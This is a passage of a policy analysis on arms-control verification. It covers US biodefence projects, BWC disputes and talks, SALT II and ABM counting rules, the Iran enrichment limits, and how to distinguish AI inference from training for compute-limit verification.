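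Bacchus was probably lawful. The microbes were harmless and had a protective justification, so the rule on agents did not prohibit them. The plant contained no bomb or sprayer, and ordinary commercial equipment is not "designed" for hostile purposes. Learning to recognise a hidden germ factory also helps catch violators.

A facility that can grow a harmless microbe can probably grow a similar harmful one. A foreign intelligence agency that discovered a secret facility in the desert for growing microbes could not have known that its owners meant to make only simulants. The White House could have done little to clarify the facility's purpose, because the Pentagon had not told it that the facility existed.

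#### Jefferson

The third project was still a plan in September 2001. In 1995, Russian scientists had told a conference in Britain that they had put genes from a food-poisoning bacterium into the anthrax microbe. In 1997 they published results showing that the new strain resisted Russia's anthrax vaccine in hamsters. The Pentagon had just decided to vaccinate American soldiers with a different vaccine, and it wanted to know whether that vaccine would work against the new strain.

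Russia repeatedly promised a sample of the strain but never delivered it. Victoria Clarke, the Pentagon's spokeswoman, said in September 2001 that Russia's export control commission had not yet decided on the request. The CIA had drawn up plans to recreate the strain but hesitated because it had no specific report that an adversary was trying to turn the strain into a weapon. The Defense Intelligence Agency then took over the plan as part of its Project Jefferson. Pentagon lawyers approved it, though Clarke said work would not start until further reviews were complete.

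Jefferson has a good case under the rule on agents. The most direct way to find out whether a vaccine protects against a strain is to test it against that strain, and the tests need only small quantities. Soldiers were receiving the vaccine, so the Americans had an obvious reason to test it. The case is also stronger because they planned to copy a strain that other scientists had already described, which is less provocative than inventing a new one.

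But the same argument could justify much more. A government could create a series of increasingly dangerous microbes, using each to test the defences it had built against the one before, and claim a protective purpose every time. Its rivals could do the same, partly because they feared the first government's collection. The Russian scientists also had an innocent explanation, which was that the two bacteria occur side by side in nature and the scientists wanted to see what happened when they crossed them. Neither government could have confirmed the other's explanation by examining the strain.

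#### What secrecy cost

The Bush administration called the projects "fully consistent" with the convention. Mary Elizabeth Hoinkes, a former general counsel of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, called this reading a "gross misrepresentation". James Leonard, who had led the US delegation that negotiated the treaty, judged the research, as the journalists described it to him, "foolish, but not illegal". His opinion deserves some weight, even about Clear Vision, because he knew what the negotiators had meant. But he thought governments should do such work openly, because disclosure is evidence of a "clean heart".

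Leonard's point matters more under this treaty than under one that limits range or yield, because legality here depends on purpose. A hidden project looks worse than the same project in a published paper, even if both are lawful. Some Clinton administration officials conceded that the United States would have protested loudly if a country it distrusted had built a model bomb and a germ factory while planning more potent anthrax. A foreign analyst who combined the clues, as the Americans had done at Krasnoyarsk, could have concluded that the United States was rebuilding its biological arsenal. That conclusion would probably have been wrong, since the journalists described no stockpile and no preparations to use one.

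Other governments said little in public. According to the Acronym Institute, American allies said privately that they would have protested openly if not for the attacks of 11 September. A European official told Brugger that the disclosures would make it easier for others to describe their own work as legitimate biodefence.

### Why the convention has no inspectors

The BWC's negotiators did not provide for inspectors or an organisation to employ them. Some of the reasons were political, as described earlier, but biology also makes inspection difficult. An inspector can't weigh the microbes and compare the total with last year's, as a nuclear inspector can with plutonium. The equipment is common in hospitals, universities and breweries, and staff can clean a tank before inspectors arrive. An inspector who finds a dangerous microbe still has to judge why the laboratory keeps it.

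In the 1990s governments began negotiating a protocol, an additional treaty to make compliance easier to check. The draft required countries to declare the sites where they did defensive research involving gene-splicing or the germs most likely to be used in weapons, and it made those sites subject to international inspection. In 2001 the United States rejected the draft, and the talks stopped. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, note that governments knew the United States was critical, but few expected it to reject both the draft and the negotiating format.

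Some American officials told Miller and colleagues that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for this decision. When Clarke was asked publicly whether there was a connection, he answered "Absolutely not", but added that the protocol "would make it very hard to do biodefense". His objection was close to the reason the other officials gave. The Battelle laboratory in Ohio that was going to produce the modified anthrax was among the sites that the draft protocol would probably have opened to inspectors.

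Inspectors there would have faced both constraints that Vaynman and Volpe describe. They might have found a vaccine-resistant strain along with documents describing its purpose as defensive, and they would have had to decide whether to believe the documents. They might also have learned whether the vaccine protecting American soldiers worked, which would be valuable information for an enemy. National security officials under both presidents feared that the protocol would reveal American vulnerabilities to adversaries.

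This objection has some force but is not decisive. Inspectors can work under rules that limit what they see, and a state can often show that a project exists and has a plausible purpose without handing over the results. The objection also protected Clear Vision, a project whose legality the government's own experts disputed. An American official who knew that an inspector might ask about the replica bomb would probably have consulted the White House before building it.

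### What the annual declarations reveal

Without a protocol, the main routine source of information is a set of annual declarations known as confidence-building measures. Governments report on subjects including their high-containment laboratories, biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks of disease. The convention does not mention these declarations. The parties agreed on them later as a political commitment, and no one is responsible for checking whether they are true.

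More governments now file declarations. According to CBW Events (2025), states had submitted 117 by the middle of one of that year's sessions, a record for the sixth year in a row. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs counts 189 states parties in *Biological Weapons Convention*, so about 62 per cent had filed.

Declarations are best at describing ordinary laboratories that nobody suspects, and much worse at revealing the kind of work that caused controversy in 2001. Bionity's *Project Clear Vision*, an encyclopedia entry copied from Wikipedia and therefore weak evidence, states that the United States had left its secret projects out of its declarations. This is plausible, since few people in the government knew about them. Even unverified declarations help a little, because if a satellite or a defector reveals a biodefence site that a state left off its list, the state has to explain the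 omission as well as the site.

### The laboratories in Ukraine

In 2022 the convention's procedures for handling suspicion faced their hardest test, over Russian claims that US-supported laboratories in Ukraine were part of a weapons programme. The United States had supported the laboratories for years through a threat reduction programme, which it described as helping them store pathogens safely and detect outbreaks. In *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention Confronting False Allegations and Disinformation*, Zanders (2023) describes a low-level Russian campaign of about ten years that escalated shortly after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

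The US programme was public. *Allegations against the US and Ukraine* (2022), a briefing for diplomats, records that at a BWC meeting in November 2021, Russia and China complained about the "military biomedical activities" of the United States and its allies, and the United States submitted a paper describing its programme.

#### Consultation under Article V

Under Article V, the parties promise to consult one another about problems, and any party can ask for a formal consultative meeting. Russia did so on 29 June 2022, after taking the charges to the UN Security Council three times, according to Quinn (2022), in *Russia Calls Meeting of Biological Weapons Convention*. It was only the second such meeting in the convention's history. The first followed Cuba's 1997 accusation that the United States had dropped agricultural pests on Cuban crops, and the parties could not agree about what had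 happened. They published only the procedural report of that meeting and kept the substantive one private, according to Think Global Health.

The 2022 meeting took place in Geneva, mostly from 5 to 9 September. Russia said it had more than 2,000 pages of documents showing that researchers in 46 Ukrainian laboratories, under American control, had worked on dangerous and economically important infections. It argued that the laboratories kept types and quantities of pathogens that had no peaceful justification. In *On the sanitary and epidemiological situation in Ukraine* (2022), the Russian Foreign Ministry also proposed judging the laboratories' purpose by the state of public health in Ukraine.

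This was a reasonable way to frame a charge under Article I. If a laboratory claims to serve public health, other states may fairly ask whether its collection matches the diseases the country has or might expect. But the evidence did not support the conclusion. Public health laboratories study some dangerous diseases because they are rare and an outbreak would be a disaster, and veterinary laboratories keep samples of livestock diseases that could ruin farmers. Documents showing such work fit the American description of the programme at least as well as the Russian one. At Krasnoyarsk, by contrast, the radar's location and direction made no sense for the purpose Moscow claimed. Munitions, or production far beyond what research needed, would have been stronger evidence of a weapons programme because they have little peaceful use.

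The American and Ukrainian delegations answered the charges in a series of presentations. Price (2022), in *Conclusion of Article V Formal Consultative Meeting under the Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department press statement, claimed that they had exposed Russian disinformation in front of delegations from 89 countries. The United States was judging its own performance, but Zanders, an independent scholar who has followed the convention for decades, reached the same conclusion. In its final report, the BWC Formal Consultative Meeting (2022) welcomed the efforts of all three countries to clarify their positions and recorded that "No consensus was reached regarding the outcome". Agreement was very unlikely, because the meeting decided by consensus and both the accuser and the accused took part.

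#### The complaint under Article VI

In October 2022 Russia became the first state to invoke Article VI, which lets a party lodge a complaint with the Security Council and obliges the others to cooperate with any investigation the Council starts. Russia asked the Council to investigate military biological activities in Ukraine. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the investigation. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Lentzos writes in *Biological weapon allegations* that Council members did not find the evidence convincing.

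The proposal failed for lack of support because of the abstentions, so no veto was needed. But any permanent member could have vetoed it, and could also veto a complaint against Russia or China. The Article VI procedure is therefore of little use against the countries with the largest military research programmes.

International inspectors might have helped here, mainly by informing countries with no stake in the dispute, which had to choose between two sets of national claims. An innocent state would also have gained, because it could have offered evidence beyond its own word. A government making an accusation in bad faith, however, can reject inspectors' findings as easily as its opponent's claims.

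According to The Trench's *The BTWC Confronting False Allegations And Disinformation*, the dispute also kept the parties at the late-2022 review conference from formally reviewing how the treaty was operating, because Russia would not let the final document mention the consultative meeting or the Security Council vote.

### The verification talks of 2025 and 2026

The 2022 conference created a working group on strengthening the convention, which put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group decides by consensus and must report to the next review conference in 2027. Delegates had agreed on about half of the draft report by the end of the group's December 2025 session, according to CBW Events (2025). The annual meeting of the parties that followed opened and closed on the same day because Russia raised procedural objections (CBW Events, *A brief Meeting of States Parties and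 a chance for more consultations*, 2025).

#### The American proposal to use AI

The United States had been reluctant to discuss verification since 2001, so many diplomats were surprised when President Trump promised at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 to lead an international effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". The White House published no plan for this. On 15 December, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno presented the idea at a lunchtime event in Geneva, whose flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" as its first question.

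*A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on Zanders's blog The Trench, reports that DiNanno thought AI might help governments complete their annual declarations, flag worrying research, monitor supply chains, trace the source of an outbreak and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He mentioned verification again in his last paragraph but did not connect it to AI. The speakers then avoided questions about how anyone could establish that an AI system was reliable enough for the job.

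An AI system could usefully compare a country's declaration with its scientific publications and equipment purchases, and point out a laboratory that appears in one source but not another. The *Georgetown Security Studies Review* article *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* similarly argues that AI cannot create a verification regime that the parties have not agreed to, but can help them collect and compare information.

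Identifying violations would be much harder for AI. Suppose, for illustration, that a system reviewed 10,000 laboratories, five of which were working on weapons, and that it correctly flagged four of the five and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the rest. It would flag about 104 laboratories, of which about 100 would be innocent. Inspectors would then have to visit the laboratories to tell them apart, and the convention has no inspectors. An accuser could also present a flag as proof, much as Russia presented lists of pathogens.

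Fluegel (2025) argued in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that the details of Trump's proposal mattered less than the political opening it created. If Washington is now willing to discuss verification at all, other governments might be able to steer the discussion towards something more useful than the original proposal.

#### The sessions of 2026

The American position in the working group has been more cautious than the speech. In February 2026 there was a clear consensus that the 2027 conference should set up a further group on compliance and verification, but delegations disagreed about whether to mention "possible legally-binding measures" and what verification should cover. The United States wanted to limit it to Articles I and II, which ban having biological weapons and require their destruction. Many others wanted a wider scope, and some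 wanted to include Article X, on peaceful cooperation in biology. In August the United States again raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

The August session nevertheless made progress, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). The Dutch diplomat coordinating the verification text found a compromise based on the wording of Article I, and delegates accepted almost all of it. They also agreed a paragraph on improving the annual declarations. During that discussion, Russia pressed the parties to consider its earlier proposal on overseas military laboratories, the subject of its complaint about Ukraine. By the end, delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks. The remaining disputes include sanctions and export controls, which have little to do with verification but could block the report. All agreed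 passages are provisional until the group adopts the whole text.

Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, told the working group's August session that the process "risks imploding" if the group fails. The group has one more session, from 7 to 11 December 2026. If it succeeds, the 2027 conference will probably create another group to discuss verification, which will not lead directly to inspections. The working group's chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, has suggested looking for decisions that the 2027 conference could put into effect immediately, because the next opportunity would be the review conference in 2032.

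## Rules written to separate look-alike systems

Nuclear arms negotiators sometimes avoided the judgments of purpose that the BWC requires by writing rules that an outsider could apply without knowing the owner's intentions. In some cases they also required the owner to change the system itself.

### Bombers and tankers under SALT II

In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), known as SALT II after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which had also produced the ABM Treaty. It allowed each side a combined total of 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 in 1981. The treaty did not provide for inspectors, so each government had to count the other's weapons by national technical means.

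Aircraft were hard to count because one airframe can do several jobs. The Soviet Union used 31 of its Myasishchev aircraft, known to Americans as Bison bombers, as tankers to refuel other planes. Satellite images could show how many planes were on an airfield, but could not easily show which ones could still drop bombs. The negotiators therefore agreed to count any aircraft of a heavy bomber type as a bomber unless it had "functionally related observable differences" showing that it could not do a bomber's job.

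Such a difference had to be visible to the other side and affect what the aircraft could do. New paint is visible but does not stop a plane from carrying bombs. Removing the bomb-aiming electronics would make the plane a poor bomber, but nobody could see the change from orbit. Rebuilding the bomb bay without doors might satisfy both conditions.

The Soviet Union promised to alter its 31 tankers within six months of the treaty's entry into force. Even if they really were just tankers, it would have had to pay for the alterations to prove it, and it would have lost the option of turning them back into bombers in a crisis. The United States wanted to remove that option, but doing so would have burdened an honest Soviet government as much as a dishonest one.

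For some aircraft the parties accepted a weaker test. SALT II had a separate limit that covered bombers carrying cruise missiles with ranges above 600 kilometres. A B-52 counted as a heavy bomber with or without such missiles, so the two versions needed only "externally observable differences", which did not have to affect what the aircraft could do. The United States added small curved fairings (strakelets) where the wings of its missile-carrying B-52Gs met the body. The strakelets made these aircraft easy to identify from above, but an aircraft without them might still have been able to carry the missiles.

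The negotiators did not always require a visible difference. The Tupolev-142, a submarine hunter, was a version of the Tupolev-95 bomber, but the parties agreed to treat it as a different type and added that this set no precedent.

The SALT II negotiators had more trouble with the Backfire, a Soviet bomber that could hit targets in Europe and, with refuelling, perhaps the United States. No change to the aircraft could have ruled out one mission without also spoiling it for the other. The United States conceded that the Backfire was not a heavy bomber, and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave President Carter a written assurance that the Soviet Union would not give it intercontinental range or increase its rate of production. Croker (2012), a study written while Americans were still debating whether to ratify the treaty, calls the Backfire one of the most popular issues among its opponents.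 Their complaint had some basis, because the United States could count new Backfires but could not be sure how the Soviet Union would refuel them in a war.

### Counting every missile of a type

Both countries were also putting several warheads on one missile, each aimed at a different target. These warheads are called MIRVs, short for multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles. Satellite photographs can show a silo's lid but not how many warheads are on the missile inside.

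Flight tests are much easier to observe, because radars can track the warheads as they separate. SALT II therefore counted every missile of a type as having MIRVs if either side had ever tested that type with two or more independently aimed warheads, even if it had also flown with one. The same rule applied to launchers, so a silo of a type built and tested for MIRVed missiles counted even if it held something else.

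This rule overcounted by design. The drawback was clearest at two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk. *SALT MIRV Verification*, a 1976 memorandum by Iklé, the director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported that the fields had 180 launchers of the type that Americans associated with the SS-19, a MIRVed missile. American intelligence thought that some held SS-19s and others held the SS-11, an older missile without MIRVs, but had no hard evidence of the mix. Soviet negotiators said that most held missiles without MIRVs and asked the Americans to treat the two fields as a special case.

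SALT II counted all 180 launchers as launchers of MIRVed missiles. If the Soviet account was true and the mix had not changed, the Soviet Union agreed to count at least 91 launchers that held no MIRVs, or about 11 per cent of the 820 launchers for land-based MIRVed missiles that the treaty allowed each side. The overcount had little immediate effect because the Soviet Union declared only 576 such launchers in November 1978, but it would have mattered more as the total approached the limit.

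The alternative would have been to let Americans look inside the silos, which the Soviet Union was very unlikely to accept. For future construction, the parties agreed that if either side built or substantially changed a launcher after the treaty took effect, its exterior had to make clear whether it was for MIRVed missiles. Designers can provide for this at little expense before the concrete is poured, but altering 180 finished silos would have been much harder.

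Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union ratified SALT II, but both observed its main limits until 1986, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52* reported that the United States then exceeded each side's combined limit of 1,320 MIRVed missile launchers and bombers carrying long-range cruise missiles. It had been dismantling old Poseidon submarines and their missile tubes to stay within that limit as it equipped more B-52s with cruise missiles. The 131st bomber put the total over 1,320, which implies that the country still had 1,190 MIRVed launchers.

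The counting rules made it easy to see that the United States had gone over the limit, so nobody needed to argue about it. But the rules gave the Reagan administration no reason to stay under the limit. The administration had decided to stop observing the treaty, and it justified this partly by accusing the Soviet Union of violations.

### When is an air-defence missile "tested in an ABM mode"?

The ABM Treaty allowed defences against aircraft. The Soviet Union had thousands of anti-aircraft missiles, and the United States worried that it might upgrade them into a nationwide missile defence without building any declared ABM launchers. Article VI(a) therefore banned giving air-defence missiles, launchers and radars the ability to counter strategic (long-range) ballistic missiles, and banned testing them "in an ABM mode", a phrase the treaty did not define.

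In April 1972, shortly before the signing, the United States gave its interpretation of "tested in an ABM mode." A radar would meet that description if, for example, it took measurements on a cooperative target as the target re-entered the atmosphere. Radars used only to gather data or keep a test range safe were exempt. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), a declassified hearing with supporting documents, describes the dispute that followed. In 1973 and 1974, American observers found signs that the radar of the Soviet SA-5 anti-aircraft system was tracking strategic missiles in flight.

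This evidence fitted two explanations. The Soviet Union might have been upgrading the SA-5, or it might have been using a convenient radar to measure its own missile tests, which was allowed even under the American reading. The State Department's report noted that an upgrade would have required much more testing, of a different form, and visible changes to the SA-5's other components, and that no such changes had appeared.

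The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission. Soviet officials denied testing any air-defence radar in an ABM mode and pointed out that the treaty did not limit the use of such radars for range safety or measurement. The tracking stopped shortly afterwards. This was a good result for the United States, but it did not reveal the Soviet motive, since a government caught cheating would stop, and an innocent one might also stop to end the argument.

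The parties then wrote a clarification, the Agreed Statement of 1 November 1978. An interceptor now counted as tested in an ABM mode if it had been used in an attempt, successful or not, to hit a strategic ballistic missile or a target that flew like one. The statement also set conditions for radars. The rule now depended on what happened in a test rather than why the test took place, but the statement gave no speed or range at which a target began to fly like a strategic missile.

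Graybeal, the former US representative on the commission, thought this kind of vagueness was useful. He told the senators in 1979 that specific limits on the meaning of "tested in an ABM mode" could invite the other side "to design around the limitations", while general language left more room to challenge suspicious activity.

His argument is reasonable, but another dispute in the same hearing counts against it. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive weapons banned converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones. The Soviet Union refused to define "heavy", so the United States declared that it would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest existing light one. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, which was much larger than the missile it replaced. The United States complained, but had to admit this was not a violation.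 SALT II finally defined a heavy missile as one whose launch weight or throw-weight (roughly, the weight it can send towards its targets) exceeded that of the heaviest light missile already deployed. The SS-19 was in service by then, and the definition counted it as light.

Vague language probably helps the accuser only when the accused is willing to change its behaviour to end a complaint. The Soviet Union could stop using a radar in tests without losing much, but it would not give up a new missile because of an American statement it had explicitly refused to accept.

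### The 1997 line between missile defences

In the 1990s the United States wanted defences against shorter-range missiles, such as those Iraq had fired in the 1991 Gulf War. The ABM Treaty did not ban these theatre missile defences, but their interceptors were designed to hit ballistic missiles, so they were much harder to distinguish from forbidden ABM interceptors than anti-aircraft missiles had been. Russia feared that the United States would use them against Russian long-range missiles.

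On 26 September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine agreed a numerical line. Under the Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997), a system based on land, at sea or in the air did not count as having ABM capabilities, or as tested in an ABM mode, if it kept within three limits during testing:

- its interceptor flew no faster than 3 kilometres per second;
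- the target missile flew no faster than 5 kilometres per second;
- the target missile's range was no more than 3,500 kilometres.

The target limits follow from the physics of ballistic flight. Ignoring air resistance, a missile needs a speed of slightly over 5 kilometres per second to fly 3,500 kilometres, and about 7 to fly 10,000. The speed and range limits are therefore nearly equivalent, but the speed limit also rules out a target that the range limit would allow, a short-range missile with an extra rocket stage that drives it downwards at the speed of an intercontinental warhead.

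The interceptor limit restricted the area that a system could defend. If a defender has 200 seconds to reach an incoming warhead, an interceptor averaging 3 kilometres per second can meet it up to 600 kilometres away. One averaging 5.5 kilometres per second can meet it up to 1,100 kilometres away, which more than triples the area within reach. The limit of 3 kilometres per second also suited the United States because, by most public estimates, THAAD, the US Army's planned theatre interceptor, flew slightly slower.

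The negotiators also agreed to measure speed in coordinates fixed to the rotating Earth. The ground at the equator moves at about 0.46 kilometres per second around the Earth's axis. Without an agreed frame, two governments could correctly report different speeds for the same interceptor flying east there, one 2.8 kilometres per second and the other nearly 3.3.

The rule was weak because it counted only performance in tests. The State Department's *Fact Sheet on First Agreed Statement* (1997) defined the slower systems by their "maximum demonstrated velocities". An interceptor that never exceeded 3 kilometres per second in a test might have been able to fly faster, much as, under the INF Treaty, a ballistic missile could have more range than it had shown.

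For faster interceptors, the Standing Consultative Commission's *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) kept the target limits, but meeting them did not guarantee that a system complied with the ABM Treaty. Each government had to judge that for its own fast interceptors. The parties banned space-based interceptors of this kind "to preclude the possibility of ambiguous situations". They also had to provide information about each new fast system, which came under the agreed transparency measures at least 180 days before its first planned launch.

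The greatest ambiguity therefore remained around the systems that worried Russia most. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin tried to reduce it at Helsinki in March 1997 by declaring their plans. According to the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997), they stated that neither side planned land-based or air-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second, or sea-based ones faster than 4.5. These declarations gave Russia some idea of what to expect, but either government could later change its plans.

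The line never took legal effect. The agreed statements could enter into force only together with a memorandum that recognised Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine as the Soviet Union's successors under the ABM Treaty. The Arms Control Association's *New START II and ABM Documents* presents the statements and the memorandum as one package with changes to START II, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons.

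This link made a technical compromise depend on a much larger political argument. Many Republican senators thought the ABM Treaty had lapsed with the Soviet Union, and hoped to defeat the memorandum for that reason. Clinton never sent the memorandum to the Senate. Russia's parliament approved the package in 2000 but made START II conditional on American approval of the ABM documents, so START II did not enter into force either. The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, which made the line irrelevant. No government ever had to apply the line to a disputed test, so its practical value is uncertain.

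### Uranium enrichment in the 2015 Iran deal

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to 3 to 5 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. A centrifuge raises the proportion of uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas at high speed. An inspector who sees Iran enriching uranium to 3.67 per cent can't tell whether Iran will stop there.

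In July 2015 Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States to limit its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action. The enrichment limits were meant to lengthen Iran's breakout time, the time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one bomb once it decided to do so. Iran could enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 per cent, keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium gas (about 203 kilograms of uranium), and use no more than 5,060 of its basic centrifuges for enrichment.

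#### How the limits lengthened breakout

Separative work units (SWU) measure the effort needed to separate isotopes. An International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) benchmark for one bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 28 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. If a plant leaves 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste, producing a kilogram of this weapon-grade uranium takes about 193 SWU from natural uranium, but only about 69 from uranium already enriched to 3.67 per cent. Almost two-thirds of the work is therefore done by the time the uranium is suitable for a power station.

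Before the deal, Iran was running about 10,000 centrifuges and had several tonnes of low-enriched uranium. At roughly 0.9 SWU per centrifuge per year, the plant could do about 9,000 SWU a year. Starting from its stock, Iran needed about 1,900 SWU to make enough uranium for a bomb, which would have taken two to three months.

The 203 kilograms of low-enriched uranium allowed under the deal would yield less than 8 kilograms of weapon-grade material. Iran would have to make the other 20 kilograms needed for a bomb from natural uranium, which raises the total enrichment work to about 4,400 SWU. Its 5,060 centrifuges could do about 4,550 SWU a year, so breakout would take nearly a year. The Obama administration gave a similar figure, though it also had to account for how quickly Iran could reinstall its stored centrifuges.

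Neither cap would have been enough alone. By the same arithmetic, capping only the stock gives about six months, and capping only centrifuges gives about five.

American negotiators had used similar reasoning in 1974, when the Standing Consultative Commission wrote procedures for dismantling old missile launchers. Graybeal explained to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that, under these procedures, reactivating a launcher had to take at least as long as building a new one. The Americans did not need to know whether the Soviet Union intended to reuse a launcher, because reusing it would save no time.

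#### What the deal cost, and what it left to judgement

Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and removed about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges. It also accepted a programme too small to fuel power reactors, the civilian purpose it claimed. Fuelling a large reactor takes roughly 100,000 separative work units (SWU) a year, over twenty times what the permitted centrifuges could do, whereas enriching uranium for one bomb takes about 5,000. A plant big enough to fuel one power station could therefore make material for many bombs. No cap could have let Iran fuel its own reactors without also letting it make a bomb's worth of material quickly, so Iran had to keep buying reactor fuel from Russia.

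With these limits, inspectors could verify compliance by measuring uranium and counting machines. In 2016 Iran twice slightly exceeded a similar 130-tonne limit on heavy water, which some reactors use, and resolved the problem by shipping the excess abroad. The deal also banned work on designing a nuclear weapon, including computer simulations of nuclear explosions. Inspectors had nothing to count under that ban, and governments disagreed about how far the IAEA could check compliance with it.

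Although the IAEA repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the main nuclear limits, President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He objected that the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover Iran's missiles or its conduct in the region. From mid-2019 Iran openly exceeded the limits one after another, and in April 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 per cent. By the earlier arithmetic, reaching that level takes about 98 per cent of the work needed to produce weapon-grade material.

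By June 2025 the IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further. Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States bombed three of its nuclear sites. Iran then suspended cooperation with the inspectors. In September 2025 France, Germany and the United Kingdom brought back UN sanctions, using a clause in the UN resolution that had endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal. Iran, Russia and China called this legally void, but none of the deal's enrichment limits was still working, and in October Iran declared that they had expired.

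### What the rules needed

A rule based on a visible feature works only if the owner lets others see it. A ban on deliberate concealment, like the one in the ABM Treaty, does not guarantee this, because a government can also cover things for ordinary reasons. Graybeal considered only one Soviet complaint about American conduct real, and it concerned shelters that the United States had put over Minuteman missile silos. The shelters kept rain off the building sites, but they also kept the Soviet Union from seeing from above whether the silos had been changed.

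A limit on measured performance works only if both sides can record the tests and the owner has a reason to run them. Military engineers rarely trust a weapon they have not tested, so a limit on tests restricts them even if they want to cheat. But they may learn enough from permitted tests or computer models to be confident in a system they have never tested beyond the limit.

Counting a stock requires a reliable starting figure and continuous access afterwards. Iran stopped giving inspectors some of the deal's extra access in 2021 and had their cameras removed in 2022. The IAEA later said it had lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. Renewed access would not by itself restore the count, because inspectors could examine the machines Iran showed them but could not know how many it had built unmonitored.

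## Inference and training on the same AI chips

Limits on AI training face much the same problem as limits on uranium enrichment, because a chip that runs a finished model can also train a new one. Both jobs consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and an operator can switch a data centre from one to the other by loading different software. Neither a satellite photograph nor a walk among the servers would show the change.

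### What the chips do

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During inference, the chips pass the text so far through the model's weights, layer by layer, to predict the next token. Engineers call this calculation a forward pass. The chips add the new token to the text and repeat the calculation until the answer is complete.

Pre-training starts with the same forward pass, but on text where the system already has the correct next token. The chips compare the prediction with that token, then work backwards through the layers to calculate the gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the error. The system uses the gradients to adjust the weights slightly, and a large run repeats this process on new batches of text for weeks or months. By a common rule of thumb, the forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token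 and the backward pass about 4, so training on a token takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as producing one.

Post-training further adjusts the weights. Some of it resembles a short pre-training run on carefully chosen examples. In reinforcement learning, another post-training method, the model writes many answers to a problem, a program or another model scores them, and the system changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

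A large training run uses many copies of the model, each spread over a group of chips and working on different text. The copies have to combine their gradients regularly, usually after every step, to keep their weights from diverging. During inference the copies can run independently, because one user's answer does not depend on another's.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimate how much more network traffic training needs than inference for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradients take up about 1.34 terabytes. If each copy of the model sends and receives that much in a ten-second training step, it needs about 270 gigabytes per second. A group of 72 chips serving users might produce 10,000 tokens per second per chip, which at two bytes per token is only 1.4 megabytes per second for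 the group. Training therefore needs on the order of 100,000 times as much traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call these estimates imprecise, but an error of a factor of 100 would still leave a thousandfold difference.

The other outward signs are less clear-cut:

| Sign | Pre-training | Reinforcement learning | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between copies | Very heavy | Light while the model writes answers, heavy during updates | Light |
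| Memory | Weights, gradients, a record of recent adjustments, intermediate results | A mixture, often on different chips | Weights and a working record of each conversation |
| Duration | Weeks or months for a large run | Often days or weeks | Seconds or minutes per request, but the service never stops |
| Power draw | High, rising and falling together across the cluster | Varies between the two phases | Follows demand |

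A popular AI service can keep its chips busy for months and fill their memory, so long run times and high memory use do not prove that anyone is training a model. Power draw can be more informative, but it depends on the chip, the model and the software.

### Why the line has blurred

This comparison works best for pre-training and worst for reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference. Suppose a model writes an answer and is then trained on it. By the rule of thumb, writing takes 2 FLOP per weight for each token and training takes 6, so inference is a quarter of the arithmetic. But chips write answers one token at a time, and they usually run further below their peak speed when writing than when training. If they reach 40 per cent of peak in training and 10 per cent in writing (assumed figures), writing takes up 57 per cent of the chip time. If the model writes ten answers and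 is trained only on the best one, writing takes up 93 per cent, so nearly all the project's chips would be running inference at any given moment.

Models can also learn from other models' outputs, which is called distillation. In January 2025 DeepSeek, the Chinese company that made R1, released smaller models that it had trained on about 800,000 examples produced with R1. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens (an assumption), one pass over them with a model of 70 billion weights would take about 1.7 × 10^21 FLOP, or roughly one six-hundredth of 10^24. This estimate covers the training that passed on some of R1's reasoning ability, but not the smaller models' earlier pre-training. A limit aimed at very large training runs would not cover this distillation step, and many definitions of training would exclude the inference that produced the examples.

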